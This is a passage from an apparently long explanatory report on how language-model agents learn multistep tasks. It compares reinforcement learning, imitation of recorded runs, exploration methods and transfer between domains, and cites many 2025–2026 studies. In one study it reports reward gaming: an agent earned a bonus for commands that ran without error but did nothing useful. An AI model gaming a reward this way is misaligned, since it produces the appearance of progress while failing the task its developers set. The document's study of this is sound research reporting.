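Lin and Xu cite the strictest version of the limit, a theorem that RL can't produce an answer to which the original model gives a probability of exactly zero. Language models give almost every text a tiny probability, so the theorem rules out very little. In practice, the limit is how many attempts a developer can run.

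RL can get around this limit in stages, as in the curriculum of arithmetic chains. If easier tasks reward one part of a strategy, RL can make that part common, and the whole strategy may then occur often enough for RL to reinforce it. Training at the edge of competence works this way, and it can lead to strategies that the original model would almost never have produced. Without those easier tasks, the same amount of practice might teach the model nothing.

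Tools don't remove the limit, because the model still has to choose the right tool, supply its inputs and respond sensibly to the result. This is true even though tools can return information that the model would never have written but may be able to use.

*Screenshots or Tools?* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested computer-use agents that could operate office programs and other software either by clicking on the screen or by calling text commands, such as one that replaces words throughout a document. Before training, a reasoning model with 8 billion parameters used these commands in only 55 of 309 tasks, although they were available for 230. Reinforcement learning (RL) with a reward mainly for completing the task improved results on the training tasks but not on others. The model almost never used the harder commands successfully, so RL had little to reinforce.

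The researchers then added a small bonus for each new command that ran without an error. Within 23 training steps, the share of spreadsheet tasks in which the agent used commands rose from 3% to 33%, but its accuracy on new tasks didn't improve. Nearly all the commands ran, but none of 23 find-and-replace commands and none of 16 file conversions did what the task required. A find-and-replace command that matched nothing still ran without an error, so it earned the bonus.

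RL had taught the agent to use the commands but not to use them well. Lin and Xu saw a milder version of this problem when they rewarded early use of Python: their model ran code 3.3 times per problem instead of 1.3, with no change in accuracy. Fan's group suggests using recordings from stronger agents next, since these would contain the successful commands that the model never produces. But their bonus run was short and used only 24 tasks, so longer or more varied practice might have worked too.

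### Trying different strategies on purpose

Another remedy is to make the model's attempts more different from one another. Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration*, have the model write a short plan before each action. The method has two further parts:

1. The software samples the plan with more randomness than the action. This varies what the agent tries to do without making it clumsier at doing it.
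2. After some failed attempts, the prompt shows the model its earlier plans and asks it to criticise them and propose something else. After some successes, it asks for a new plan inspired by the one that worked.

One task was to create a note on a phone with a name ending in ".txt". The app added ".md" by default, and the only way to change this was through a menu. With ordinary sampling, the model tapped slightly different points on the file name in its 16 attempts at this step. With varied plans, it tapped several parts of the window, including the menu. RL could then reward the attempt that worked.

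Szot's group tested strategy-guided exploration in programming, phone control, app use and simulated housework. The original and trained models had the same tools, so the comparison isolates the effect of training better than Lin and Xu's does. In programming, the original model solved 69% of the training problems at least once in 2,048 attempts. The best ordinary RL method reached 64% in single attempts, and strategy-guided exploration reached 73%. In all four settings, ordinary RL stayed below the original model's best result with many attempts. Strategy-guided exploration exceeded that result in single attempts in programming and housework, and with several attempts in phone control and app use.

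This is stronger evidence for new abilities than the five questions in Zhai's experiment, because the original had far more attempts and had stopped improving when the researchers doubled them. But it comes from the problems used in training, on which a model could partly memorise solutions that it found by luck. On new tasks, the researchers measured only single attempts:

| Setting | Original | Ordinary RL | Strategy-guided exploration |
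|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 13.5% | 22.0% | 29.2% |
| Phone control | 16.7% | 21.9% | 36.7% |
| Simulated housework | 42.6% | 46.0% | 60.8% |
| App use | 47.8% | 49.3% | 66.6% |

The agents had learned something general, since memorised solutions would not help with new tasks. It is unknown whether the original model could also have solved these tasks with thousands of attempts.

The method also depends heavily on what the model learned before practice. On especially hard programming problems, it helped models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, but a model with 600 million scored close to zero with or without it. The plans come from this earlier learning, and practice can only select among plans the model can generate and carry out.

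## Whether imitating another agent can replace practice

RL can't reward a strategy that a model never tries, but another agent can demonstrate it. Every run of a capable agent produces a trajectory, so developers have plenty of material for SFT. If copying these runs is enough, a model can learn to carry out long tasks without practising them.

### Agents that learned by copying

Three projects turned language models into agents without using any RL themselves. Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMI*, fine-tuned a large model on only 78 demonstrations. Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026), in *SERA*, used about 25,000. *daVinci-Dev* (2026) describes a long stage of mid-training on records of human programming and agents' runs, followed by fine-tuning.

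| Project | Starting model | Demonstrations | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *LIMI* | GLM-4.5 (355 billion parameters) | 78 runs by GPT-5, working with four doctoral students | 73.5% on AgencyBench, up from 45.1% |
| *SERA* | Qwen3-32B | about 25,000 runs by GLM-4.6 | 49.5% on SWE-bench Verified, up from 24.4% |
| *daVinci-Dev* | Qwen2.5-72B, base version | 68.6 billion tokens of human code changes and 74,000 runs by GLM-4.6 | 58.5% on SWE-bench Verified |

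*daVinci-Dev* is the best evidence that a model can skip practice, because its starting model had received only pretraining. After fine-tuning on 18,500 successful runs by GLM-4.6, without mid-training, that model fixed 56.6% of the bugs. Mid-training added only about two points. It helped more when the fine-tuning used a smaller set of runs, mostly by an older model. There, mid-training on the human records alone raised the result from 38.0% to 46.4%. Kimi-Dev, which had practised single repair steps by RL, reached 56.2% after the same fine-tuning on GLM-4.6's runs, so its earlier practice gave it no visible advantage.

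Imitation can also compete with RL on cost. Two projects that trained Qwen3-32B by RL reached 39.4% and 42.2% on SWE-bench Verified. Shen and colleagues estimate that their imitation method matches the first result at one twenty-sixth of the cost. But those RL runs were much smaller than those used to train leading commercial models.

Fine-tuning GLM-4.5 on 10,000 recordings from another collection brought it to only 47.8% on AgencyBench, and Xiao and colleagues conclude that careful selection matters more than quantity. The *LIMI* result is less impressive than it looks, though, partly because AgencyBench has only ten tasks. The paper illustrates its demonstrations with a request to build the board game Gomoku in stages, from a simple board to a strong computer opponent, and one of the ten test tasks is to build Gomoku in much the same stages. If that request was among the 78 training demonstrations,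 the model was tested on a task very similar to one it had trained on.

The average of seven scores from other benchmarks rose only from 42.1% to 45.6% with the tools used in the demonstrations, and from 48.7% to about 50% without them. GLM-4.5's developers had also trained it by RL, including on agent tasks. The 78 examples probably taught it to apply its existing strategies to one kind of project.

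### What makes a recording useful

*SERA*'s recordings are cheap because nobody has to run tests on them. The teacher model receives a vague instruction, such as that a randomly chosen function has a certain kind of problem, and changes the code. It then writes a description of the change. In a second run, the teacher sees only this description and tries to make the same change again. The software compares the two versions line by line:

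r = (lines of the first change that reappear in the second) / (lines of the first change).

Shen's group expected recorded runs with a high r to be better training material, but in comparisons of up to 7,400 runs, students learned about as much from unchecked runs as from exact matches. A student apparently learns how to find its way around a project and turn an intended change into an edit, which a run can demonstrate even if its final answer is wrong. Keeping only successful runs is a mild form of reward, and the student didn't need it here. However, an unchecked run isn't necessarily a failed one, and the researchers expect checks to matter more once a model has learned these basic skills.

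Removing the teacher's reasoning hurt performance far more. Students that saw only the tool calls fixed 23% of the bugs, compared with 41% for students that also saw the reasoning. The 23% comes from a single training run, but results in these experiments usually varied by only one to three points between runs. The starting model fixed 24.4%, so copying actions without the reasoning did not improve it. This fits the earlier point about recordings that hide the teacher's reasons.

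### Where RL did better

Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *CM2*, compared imitation with RL on the same material. They first had a model with 8 billion parameters imitate 8,000 conversations in which an agent used tools to help a user. One copy then imitated 8,000 more complex conversations, while another practised on them by RL. The table gives results on three benchmarks of tool use:

| Benchmark | After the first imitation | More imitation | RL |
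|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench | 18.6% | 18.4% | 26.8% |
| BFCL-V4, multi-turn tasks | 19.4% | 26.8% | 36.5% |
| ToolSandbox | 56.2% | 55.3% | 68.2% |

None of the more than 5,000 tools in the conversations existed as working software. When the agent made exactly the same request as in the recording, it received the recorded result. Otherwise a language model made up a plausible one. RL also could not rely on a test to score the attempts, so GPT-5 had turned each part of the recorded conversation into a checklist of yes-or-no questions. For example, when a van cost more than the user's budget, one question was whether the agent had suggested something cheaper. Another language model answered the questions, and the reward was the weighted share of checklist items the agent satisfied.

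An agent can benefit from practice even when the tools are simulated. It still acts for itself and sees responses to its own mistakes, which a recording of another agent can't provide. The simulator's knowledge of how tools behave came from a language model, and therefore largely from text.

Both copies got the same conversations but different resources. RL took 64 GPUs and 680 hours, and it used checklists to provide feedback that the imitator never got. The recordings were also much worse for teaching than *SERA*'s. They came from a public collection of synthetic conversations so noisy that the researchers kept only about a tenth of it, and GPT-5 had shortened the reasoning. The result is good evidence that RL can continue to improve an agent that has learned most of what it can from a given set of recordings. Neither this result nor Zhai's experiment shows that better recordings would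 also have failed.

A second test in *CM2* started from a stronger model that could already reason at length. After training on 5,000 conversations designed for τ²-Bench, the version trained by imitation scored 32.8% and the version trained by RL scored 41.4%. The gap was widest on telecom tasks, where the scores were 23.7% and 37.0%, although the training had included no telecom tools.

### When the tools change

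An agent trained by imitation may learn a routine that works only with the tools in the recordings it learned from. *SERA*'s agent, for example, could get stuck rechecking edits it had already made if the format of the tool results differed slightly from the training data. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this more systematically in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* They trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by either imitation or RL until both kinds had nearly mastered a set of map lookups and calculations, and then changed the tools.

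In one test, each tool had a random label instead of a name, so the agent had to read the description to know what the tool did. In another, a familiar tool kept its name, but its description was replaced with an instruction not to use it. The imitators tended to rely on familiar names and memorised sequences of steps. The RL agents relied more on what the tools did, but their performance also dropped. They had particular trouble recognising tasks that the available tools couldn't solve, perhaps because their training rewarded them for reaching an answer.

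Lv's group then varied the recordings by altering tool names and inserting unexpected tool results. The imitators became much more robust, which suggests that uniform recordings caused a good part of the problem. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) similarly concludes that ordinary SFT can generalise as well as RL, or better, with appropriate data.

*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) offers a possible explanation. In its simplified mathematical model, SFT and RL both master the problems they train on, but RL explores and spreads its probability more evenly over the possible answers, which helps with unfamiliar prompts. Recordings that show several ways to do the same task might give a model trained to imitate them some of the same benefit. The proof covers only a single update to a shallow network, so it doesn't show what happens in a large agent.

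RL does not guarantee much transfer either. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that practice in one environment improved results in unfamiliar ones by only 3.3 to 3.4 percentage points on average, and sometimes made them worse.

### Trying actions without rewards

A model can also learn from its own actions without being told whether they succeeded. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025), Zhang, Chen and colleagues start with a recording of an expert's actions. At each point in the recording, the model proposes several alternatives to the expert's action, and the software carries them out and saves the results.

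Suppose the expert fixes the calendar's save function, and the model proposes changing the display function instead. The software makes the model's change, runs the script and finds that the date is still wrong. Training can use this result in two ways:

- The model learns to predict what each of its proposed actions leads to, and afterwards imitates the expert. This teaches it how the environment behaves.
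- The model compares the two results and writes an explanation of why the expert's action was better. It then learns to produce the explanation followed by the expert's action.

Both methods beat plain imitation in all eight environments that the researchers tried, with three different models. For the largest of the three, Llama-3.1-8B, the success rates included:

| Task | Imitation | With predictions | With explanations |
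|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 47.3% | 58.6% | 58.2% |
| Travel planning | 17.2% | 25.0% | 32.2% |
| Simulated housework | 80.5% | 85.9% | 85.2% |
| Housework in unfamiliar settings | 63.3% | 78.1% | 72.7% |

The improvement seems to come from including the consequences of the model's own actions. When the model explained the expert's choices without information about what its own alternatives led to, its success rate in online shopping fell to 25.0%, well below that of plain imitation. With that information, the model needed only an eighth of the expert recordings to outperform imitation of the full set.

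Practice usually gives a model both the results of its actions and a reward. With this method, the model still needs to act and see the results, but it can learn a good deal from them without a reward. The method still depends on an expert, and each experiment lasts only one action. The model can learn that editing the wrong function doesn't fix the date, but it gets no experience of being fifty steps into working on the wrong file.

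The researchers also continued training with RL on three of the tasks. Models that had learned from their own actions ended up doing better than those that had only imitated, and RL applied directly to the original model did worst on all three. *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* (2025) describes a related effect. Before RL, making five training passes instead of one over data about how an environment behaves raised the success rate after RL from 29% to 60%.

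### Letting a small network practise first

The agent that practises doesn't have to be a language model. In *Language-based Trial and Error Falls Behind in the Era of Experience*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small neural networks by RL to play games such as Sudoku, the number puzzle 2048 and the box-pushing game Sokoban. These networks, called scouts, don't use language. They choose directly among the legal moves, so they can play far faster than a language model. Software then turned their games into text, and a language model with 3 billion parameters imitated them before it also practised by RL.

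The finished model averaged 0.86 over all the games, out of a best possible 1, compared with 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The method also used about 60% less GPU time. Imitation alone raised the model's score to a little over 0.6, already better than RL without the scouts' games.

The benefit of imitation varied by game. In Sokoban with two boxes, it raised the success rate from zero to 45%. In Sudoku, it raised the rate to only 29%, and RL then raised it to 97%. The scouts' games contained no reasoning because the scouts were small networks that don't produce any. Wang's group believes that the model learned the rules of Sudoku from these games but had to learn to plan on its own.

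Trial and error was still necessary, but most of it took place in networks that need very little compute to run. This works for games because a small grid of numbers describes the whole situation. Such a network couldn't read a bug report or a folder of code, so it is unlikely to replace an agent's practice on software projects.

### Why RL can break a working agent

RL on tasks with tools sometimes makes an agent's performance collapse within a few training steps. Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, traced this to the special markers the software uses to detect where a tool call begins and where the model's turn ends. RL made the model more and more likely to write some of these markers, first in the middle of ordinary sentences and eventually in place of almost everything else.

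The model hadn't forgotten how to use tools. Hao's group trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model in several ways and then tested it on unfamiliar tasks, using both the training format for tool calls and a different one:

| Training | Benchmark used for training | New tasks, same format | New tasks, different format |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5% | 31.6% | 26.0% |
| Imitation | 16.75% | 24.1% | 0% |
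| RL | 0% | 0% | 24.75% |
| Imitation alternating with RL | 25.75% | 25.8% | 12.0% |

The RL model was useless in the format it had practised but almost as good as the original model in another. The imitator had adapted so closely to its training format that it couldn't use a new one. Alternating between RL and imitation gave the best result on the training benchmark. In that version, the agent learned to produce another language model's comments on the decisions in the agent's attempts. It also imitated correct solutions to tasks it had failed every time.

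Imitating first and practising afterwards was less reliable. It prevented the collapse in this model, but a second model with 1.7 billion parameters still fell to zero. Both models are small and practised on only 300 questions, so larger agents may not need the same treatment. In *CM2*, though, an 8-billion-parameter model also collapsed sooner when it was rewarded for individual steps instead of whole conversations. Imitation may therefore help partly by keeping an agent stable during practice, rather than by teaching it new strategies.

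### Who practised first

*LIMI* and *SERA* used demonstrations, and *daVinci-Dev* used agent runs, from GPT-5 and GLM models, which their developers had trained with RL. These projects therefore show that a model can become a capable agent without practising if it learns from another model that has practised. They don't establish whether the first capable agent could have learned without practice.

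A developer could record many runs of an agent that wasn't trained through practice, keep the successful ones and train a new model on them. GPT-4 could serve as that agent, since in *SWE-agent* it fixed some real bugs before RL on agent tasks was common. But attempting tasks, selecting the successes and learning from them is already a simple form of trial and error. Without the selection, there is little reason to expect the new model to surpass its teacher. Shen and colleagues found that students are largely limited by their teacher's ability and exceed it only slightly, if at all. In their best example, a student that specialised in a single large project fixed 51.1% of that project's bugs, compared with 48.9% for the teacher, a difference that could be noise. They suggest that RL may be the only way to improve the strongest models, which have no better teacher to copy.

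A model could first learn from people instead. Most of the text in *daVinci-Dev* came from about ten million changes that human programmers had made to shared code. The text for each change set out the problem, the relevant files and the edits in order, and a language model rewrote vague notes and added a summary. Without fine-tuning, a model trained on this text could work as an agent only when its mid-training also included GLM-4.6's runs.

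That doesn't necessarily show that human records aren't enough, because these records, like most finished work, leave out the searching and testing along the way. They also don't show how to write a tool call, and an agent that can't write one will fail however good its strategy is.

A fairer experiment would use recordings of people's complete working sessions. Programmers would fix bugs with the same tools as an agent while explaining their thinking aloud, and the recordings would keep every mistake. A base model trained on text from before agents' logs became common would first learn the format of tool calls from trivial examples, such as listing a folder. One copy of the model would then imitate the people, a second would imitate the same number of runs on the same bugs by an agent that had learned through practice, and a third would imitate the people and then practise by RL. The experiment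 should measure how many bugs each copy fixes and how often it recovers from its own errors.

If the first copy did as well as the other two, no AI system would have to practise to reach that level. The strategies would still come from trial and error, but by human programmers, who learn their work by doing it. A poor result would be harder to interpret, because people don't say everything they think, and *SERA*'s students learned almost nothing from actions without reasons. The researchers would therefore also need to cut reasoning from the practised agent's runs until they contained no more explanation than the human sessions, and check whether the agent was still a better teacher than the humans.

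## Whether practice in one domain carries over to others

Most of the agents described so far learned one kind of work, such as fixing bugs or looking up facts, and were tested on the same kind. If habits such as checking and backtracking carry over, a model could learn them from programming, where software can score its attempts, and apply them to accounting or travel planning. Otherwise, developers need practice tasks for each kind of work, and agents will improve only as fast as developers can build them.

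### A training loop for every part of a job

Patel (2025) argues in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that practice in one domain seems to carry over only weakly to others, because AI companies pay for practice tasks in which models navigate a web browser or build financial models in Excel. Patel considers this preparation pointless if models will soon learn on the job as people do. If they won't, Patel thinks they are a long way from replacing workers, because people don't have to rehearse every program they might use.

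Patel describes a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist's recent work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. The AI researcher said they could easily train a model to do that. Patel objects that such a model would learn how one laboratory prepares its slides, and that the biologist's next small task would need another round of training. He thinks human workers are valuable because nobody has to build a training loop for every part of their job.

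Patel considers the reply that teaching a skill once, in training, is more efficient than having every copy of a model learn it at every company. He accepts this for common tools such as browsers and terminals, but says most jobs also depend on skills specific to one company.

A stronger reply is that practice on enough different tasks may teach a model how to learn new ones. Similarly, someone who learns an unfamiliar accounting program in an afternoon has usually used several others. If so, developers could build many environments without trying to cover every job, and they would not face Patel's choice between preparing models in advance and letting them learn at work.

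### Practising on other games

In *Training a Generally Curious Agent*, Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on a small scale. They built ten groups of text-based tasks that require an agent to gather information over several turns, including twenty questions, Battleship, murder mysteries and customer service. They had a model with 8 billion parameters attempt every training task 20 times, or 100 times for the code-breaking game Mastermind. They then trained it to imitate its best runs and to favor the best run at a task over a randomly chosen worse one.

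To measure transfer, the researchers trained the model on nine groups of tasks and tested it on the tenth. In one group, the model has 20 tries to find out which of several options has the highest average reward. A good player soon drops the weak options and spends the remaining tries on the strongest few. Practice on the other nine groups raised the model's success rate at this task from 42.25% to 62.25%, but practice on other groups barely helped with Mastermind.

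When Tajwar's team instead trained the model on 100,000 ordinary conversations between people and GPT-4, it got worse at all ten groups of tasks, so training on more conversations with many turns does not alone explain the gains.

This is good evidence that a strategy for gathering information can carry over from one game to another. It is weaker evidence about office work, because every task was a text exchange of at most 21 turns, and most tasks mainly required asking informative questions.

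### From simple programs to a humanoid robot

Anthropic reported in October 2024 that it had trained its model Claude to use a computer on only a few simple programs, and that Claude could then operate others.

Models have become much better at using computers since then. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes per task, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. But a high score doesn't show transfer if the model has practised on similar software. OpenAI credits work on pretraining, RL and alignment, so it's unclear how much each contributed or how many programs the model practised on.

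Controlling a robot is a harder test because moving a hand is so unlike writing text. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes an experiment in which language models controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice episodes and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then faced ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and task details.

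The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol with 41. It never failed at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus or fitting a part onto a cart. But in 90 episodes across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

Patel had used nearly the same chores as examples when he wrote that, without a system that learns as people do, developers would have to visit a thousand homes to teach robots to pick up dishes and fold laundry. The results support him on those chores, but the models did well on several others after five practice episodes and no further training.

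Part of the explanation may be that the test resembles programming. Artificial Analysis ran the models in the software that coding agents use, so the models could write a program to move the robot, watch the result and revise the program. An agent that has learned to debug code could use the same approach to control the robot. But the test measures finished models, so it can't separate the effect of coding practice from the effects of training on text or any practice with simulated robots.

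*OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) suggests spatial reasoning as another possible source of skill. GPT-6 Astra's launch demonstrations included detailed 3D models of a house and a car transmission, and this jump in spatial reasoning led people to try it on robots. It briefly ranked first on a robot-control benchmark, ahead of models built specifically for robots. Google trained one of the first of these specialised models on 130,000 robot demonstrations. Astra still pauses for seconds at a time to plan its next movement, which is too slow for most robot work.

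Radar Digital's *OpenAI dissolves robotics team and redistributes researchers* (2026) describes a similar result from Nvidia. In simulated object handling, an agent based on GPT-6 Astra succeeded 74.8% of the time, compared with 51.0% for the best specialised model. OpenAI has since moved its robotics researchers to other teams. Shao's *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* (2026) connects this change to new thinking about how to build general-purpose robots. OpenAI knows how it trained its models, so its decision is some evidence that it expects general training to carry over.

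How much carries over also depends on what the model has to control. Researchers at Anthropic found that models mostly fail when they control a robot's joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a pretrained controller. The language model then needs less practice at moving the robot because the controller has already been trained to do it.

### When practice in one domain harms another

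Robot tests show what broadly trained models can do, but not which part of their training helped. Experiments with smaller models can isolate this by adding RL in a single environment and then testing the model elsewhere. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, which found average gains of only 3.3 to 3.4 percentage points in unfamiliar environments, also gives separate results for each training environment. For a model with 7 billion parameters, they were:

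| Practice environment | Success there before | Success there after | Average change in the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 28.6% | 86.5% | +4.8 points |
| Answering questions by search | 31.2% | 46.1% | +5.9 |
| Crafting items in a game | 33.6% | 80.9% | +6.7 |
| Simulated housework | 26.6% | 92.0% | +3.1 |
| Moving around a grid world | 67.0% | 88.8% | −3.2 |

Some individual effects were larger than the averages. Practice at answering questions by search raised the online shopping score from 28.6% to 47.1%. The original model tended to paste the whole request into the shop's search box, while the trained one searched for the important details. Practice in the grid world cut the shopping score to 10.3%. The grid world lists the available actions at every step, and the researchers think the model came to depend on that list.

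Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) found in *Paying Less Generalization Tax* that practice in one environment mostly hurt performance in others. They used RL to train a different 8-billion-parameter model in one of four environments: online shopping, simulated housework, simulated science experiments or the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. In one set of runs, the model had first imitated recordings from three of the environments. RL then lowered its success rate in every environment it wasn't practising in. For example, practice at housework reduced its success at science experiments from 18.0% to 10.0%.

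Sokoban is the least realistic of the four environments, but practice on it did less damage than practice at housework. Liu and Guan's group suggests that long plans and detailed descriptions matter more than realism because they force the model to pick out what is relevant. Four environments are too few to establish this, so the researchers varied the detail directly by adding irrelevant information, such as a kitchen monitor showing a shopping page, to half of the practice attempts.

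Adding irrelevant details helped in all six comparisons, raising average success in the other environments by a relative 6% to 43%. After practice in online shopping, for instance, success at housework was 17.8% with the details and 10.8% without them. It had been 25.8% before the practice, so the details prevented only some of the loss.

Both experiments trained small models in one environment at a time, which encourages narrow habits. Training on several environments together works better. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, a model that had practised shopping and then crafting kept almost all of its shopping skill, scoring 86.3% instead of 86.5%. This shows that one model can hold many skills, though it still had to practise each one.

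*From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a survey of RL environments, reports strong transfer from practice in mathematics, programming and science. It attributes this to the large amount of pretraining text on these subjects, which means RL mainly brings out knowledge the model already has. This fits the earlier finding that RL could extend a skill only if that skill made up about 1% of the pretraining data. Practice in programming may therefore help least with work that people rarely write about, such as one company's way of handling invoices.

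### Old habits with new tools

Even within one kind of work, an agent may fail to adapt when developers give it more tools. Liu, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *ToolAnchor*, studied Tongyi DeepResearch, an agent that had learned by RL to answer questions with text-based tools such as web search. They added three tools for images: one describes a picture, one finds the position of an object in it, and one cuts out part of a picture and searches the web for it. The table shows how often three models used each tool per question, over 100 questions about images:

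| Tool | Tongyi DeepResearch | Qwen3-30B Instruct | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 24.18 | 5.14 | 7.50 |
| Describe a picture | 1.84 | 2.37 | 1.88 |
| Find an object | 0.37 | 1.68 | 1.43 |
| Cut out and search | 0.78 | 1.02 | 1.69 |

The general-purpose models took up the new tools more readily, while the trained agent kept returning to web search. Liu and Bi's group calls this "behavioral inertia". In one run, the agent cropped out an image of a character in a green hood and searched for it. It then dismissed the results as generic, went back to broad text searches, and gave a wrong answer.

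The researchers tested whether the agent could use the tools by taking 100 failed runs on questions about images. A stronger model proposed a different choice for one decision in each run, using only what the agent had known at that point. The agent then continued by itself. It succeeded 23% of the time when Gemini 2.5 Pro made the suggestion and 11% of the time when it resumed from its own decision. So in some cases the agent could finish the task but had not chosen the right approach. The stronger model may also have supplied some of the missing reasoning.

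Some skill carried over without practice. On a larger set of 500 questions about images, the agent's score rose from 7.5% to 16.6% as soon as it had the new tools. RL with those tools raised it to 21.6%. The best version first imitated the stronger models' suggestions that had led to success, then practised by RL, and reached 28.8%. Imitation worked well here because it corrected single decisions that the agent would rarely have changed by itself.

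### What training environments cost

If transfer is limited, developers have to buy or build many environments. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* describes an environment by six components, (U, S, A, O, T, R). In a simulated accounting program, they might be:

- U, the instructions: a thousand requests to correct an invoice
- S, the possible states: everything the accounts could contain
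- A, the actions: clicks and typing
- O, the observations: what appears on the screen
- T, the rule that turns a state and an action into the next state: the program itself
- R, the reward: a check that the right figures are in the accounts

A faulty test of success can ruin training, because RL reinforces whatever earns the reward. Tajwar and colleagues therefore used a second program or language model to catch failed runs that an environment had scored as successes. They needed a lot of human effort to build their ten groups of simple tasks, even with help from GPT-4o-mini.

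Running the environments also costs money. The group needed about 250,000 attempts at its 8,427 training tasks to produce 17,181 runs to imitate and 5,260 pairs to compare. Generating these attempts took more resources than updating the model.

Work inside companies is harder to simulate. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* notes that simulators are expensive and sometimes infeasible for private systems. Records of real use are a poor substitute because they usually contain only one attempt at each task, while the common form of RL compares several attempts at the same task.

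Patel describes a supply chain of companies that build environments for AI developers. He also quotes the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who writes of "billions of dollars" spent paying doctors and other experts to write questions, example answers and reasoning. Millidge takes this spending as a sign that models lack people's general ability to learn.

But much of the spending that Millidge describes goes to examples for models to imitate, so it can't show that models need trial and error. Spending on environments is better evidence that developers find practice useful, but it doesn't show that practice is necessary, because developers would also pay for it if it were just cheaper than other methods that work. They might even build a spreadsheet environment that broader training would make unnecessary two years later, if it earned back its cost before then.

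The same reasoning weakens Patel's inference from the companies' behaviour. He points out that automating AI research does not require teaching a model to make a consultant's slides, and concludes that companies that teach this must expect models to keep learning poorly at work. But the companies may simply want to sell a product that makes good slides now.

A large developer could test whether a model needs practice in a domain to do well in it by repeating the Tajwar group's experiment with real work. It would train one model on all its environments and another on all except those involving spreadsheets, with the same total amount of practice, and then test both on spreadsheet tasks. If the second model did almost as well as the first, the spreadsheet environments would be useful but not necessary. If it did no better than a model with no practice, the developer would probably need separate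 environments for other kinds of office work too.

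## How working agents were built from 2023 to 2026

The first language-model agents had no known training by practice, but by 2026 practice was a standard part of building leading models. If agents hardly worked before developers introduced practice and worked well afterwards, and nothing else changed at the same time, that would suggest they needed it.

### Agents built by prompting

Most agents of 2023 were ordinary language models with special instructions. Hu and colleagues trace the basic pattern to a method called ReAct, in which the model follows a prompt to write down a thought, choose an action, read the result and repeat. Reflexion added notes on what had gone wrong in failed attempts, and in LATS the agent explored several possible sequences of actions. These methods left the model unchanged. The agents were slow and expensive to run, and they often failed on long tasks.

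Some developers planned the agent's steps themselves. Josh Tobin tried this at a startup before working on OpenAI's deep research agent. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s Deep Research Team on Why End-to-End Training is the Future*, a 2025 podcast interview, he describes a kind of flow chart in which the model makes some decisions but people fix the overall order. This approach quickly produced a prototype, but it failed in real use because nobody could foresee every situation. The models also made poor decisions within the flow chart. Tobin thinks this was because their training had covered similar tasks but not those decisions.

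METR (2024) measured how much a model's training and the software around it each contributed, in the study that Aschenbrenner cited. Its 195 tasks included setting up a small web server, repairing a faulty one and answering difficult questions with the help of the web. The main results for GPT-4 were:

| Agent | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Base model in a simple loop | 5% |
| June 2023 version in a simple loop | 30% |
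| June 2023 version with better prompts, more tools and a second model to choose actions | 38% |

OpenAI's further training therefore added about 25 percentage points, roughly as much as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best agent. METR's own improvements were elaborate but added only 8 points, which could be noise. At every step, the best version generated eight possible actions, and a model trained on 8,947 human ratings picked one. The open-source agent AutoGPT and a popular implementation of ReAct did noticeably worse than METR's simple loop with the same model.

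It's less clear which part of OpenAI's training helped. METR emphasizes training models to follow instructions and act as basic agents, and a model can learn both by imitation. The measured gap may also be larger than the real one, because METR spent only a day or two looking for a good prompt for the base model. Question answering and reasoning made up about 61% of the score, so the study provides little evidence about strategy on long projects.

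These results still count against the strictest claim, that a model can't carry out multistep tasks at all without practice. OpenAI isn't known to have trained GPT-4 by RL on multistep tasks with tools, but the model could evidently carry out some of them, though not reliably. It completed some of METR's tasks, and with the SWE-agent software it fixed about 18% of a set of real bugs.

### OpenAI's accounts of deep research and o3

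OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) presents an agent that searches the web for 5 to 30 minutes and then writes a report. OpenAI trained it by RL on difficult tasks that required a browser and Python. The company says the agent learned to plan and carry out multistep searches, "backtracking and reacting to real-time information where necessary". According to OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), it also learned basic browsing skills, such as clicking and scrolling, by RL. Some training tasks had known answers and others came with a list of criteria, and a reasoning model graded the attempts.

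Isa Fulford, who led the project with Tobin, says in the interview that the agent has to adapt its strategy to what it finds online. Fulford doubts that anyone could write a program as flexible as the behaviour the model learned through training.

Two months later, OpenAI (2025) similarly reported that RL had taught its o3 and o4-mini models both how to use tools and when to use them. Venhoff's group reached a similar conclusion about reasoning models without tools, where RL seemed mainly to teach the model when to use steps it could already carry out.

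OpenAI's accounts are good evidence of how it trained these models, but they don't establish what the models could do beforehand. Other models could already backtrack without this training, so "learned" may mean that the agent began to backtrack more often or at better moments. The published scores don't settle this either. Deep research scored 26.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions, compared with 9.1% for the earlier reasoning model o1, but only deep research could browse the web and run Python during the test. On GAIA, a test of practical questions that often require tools, deep research scored 67.4%, only about four points above the previous best system.

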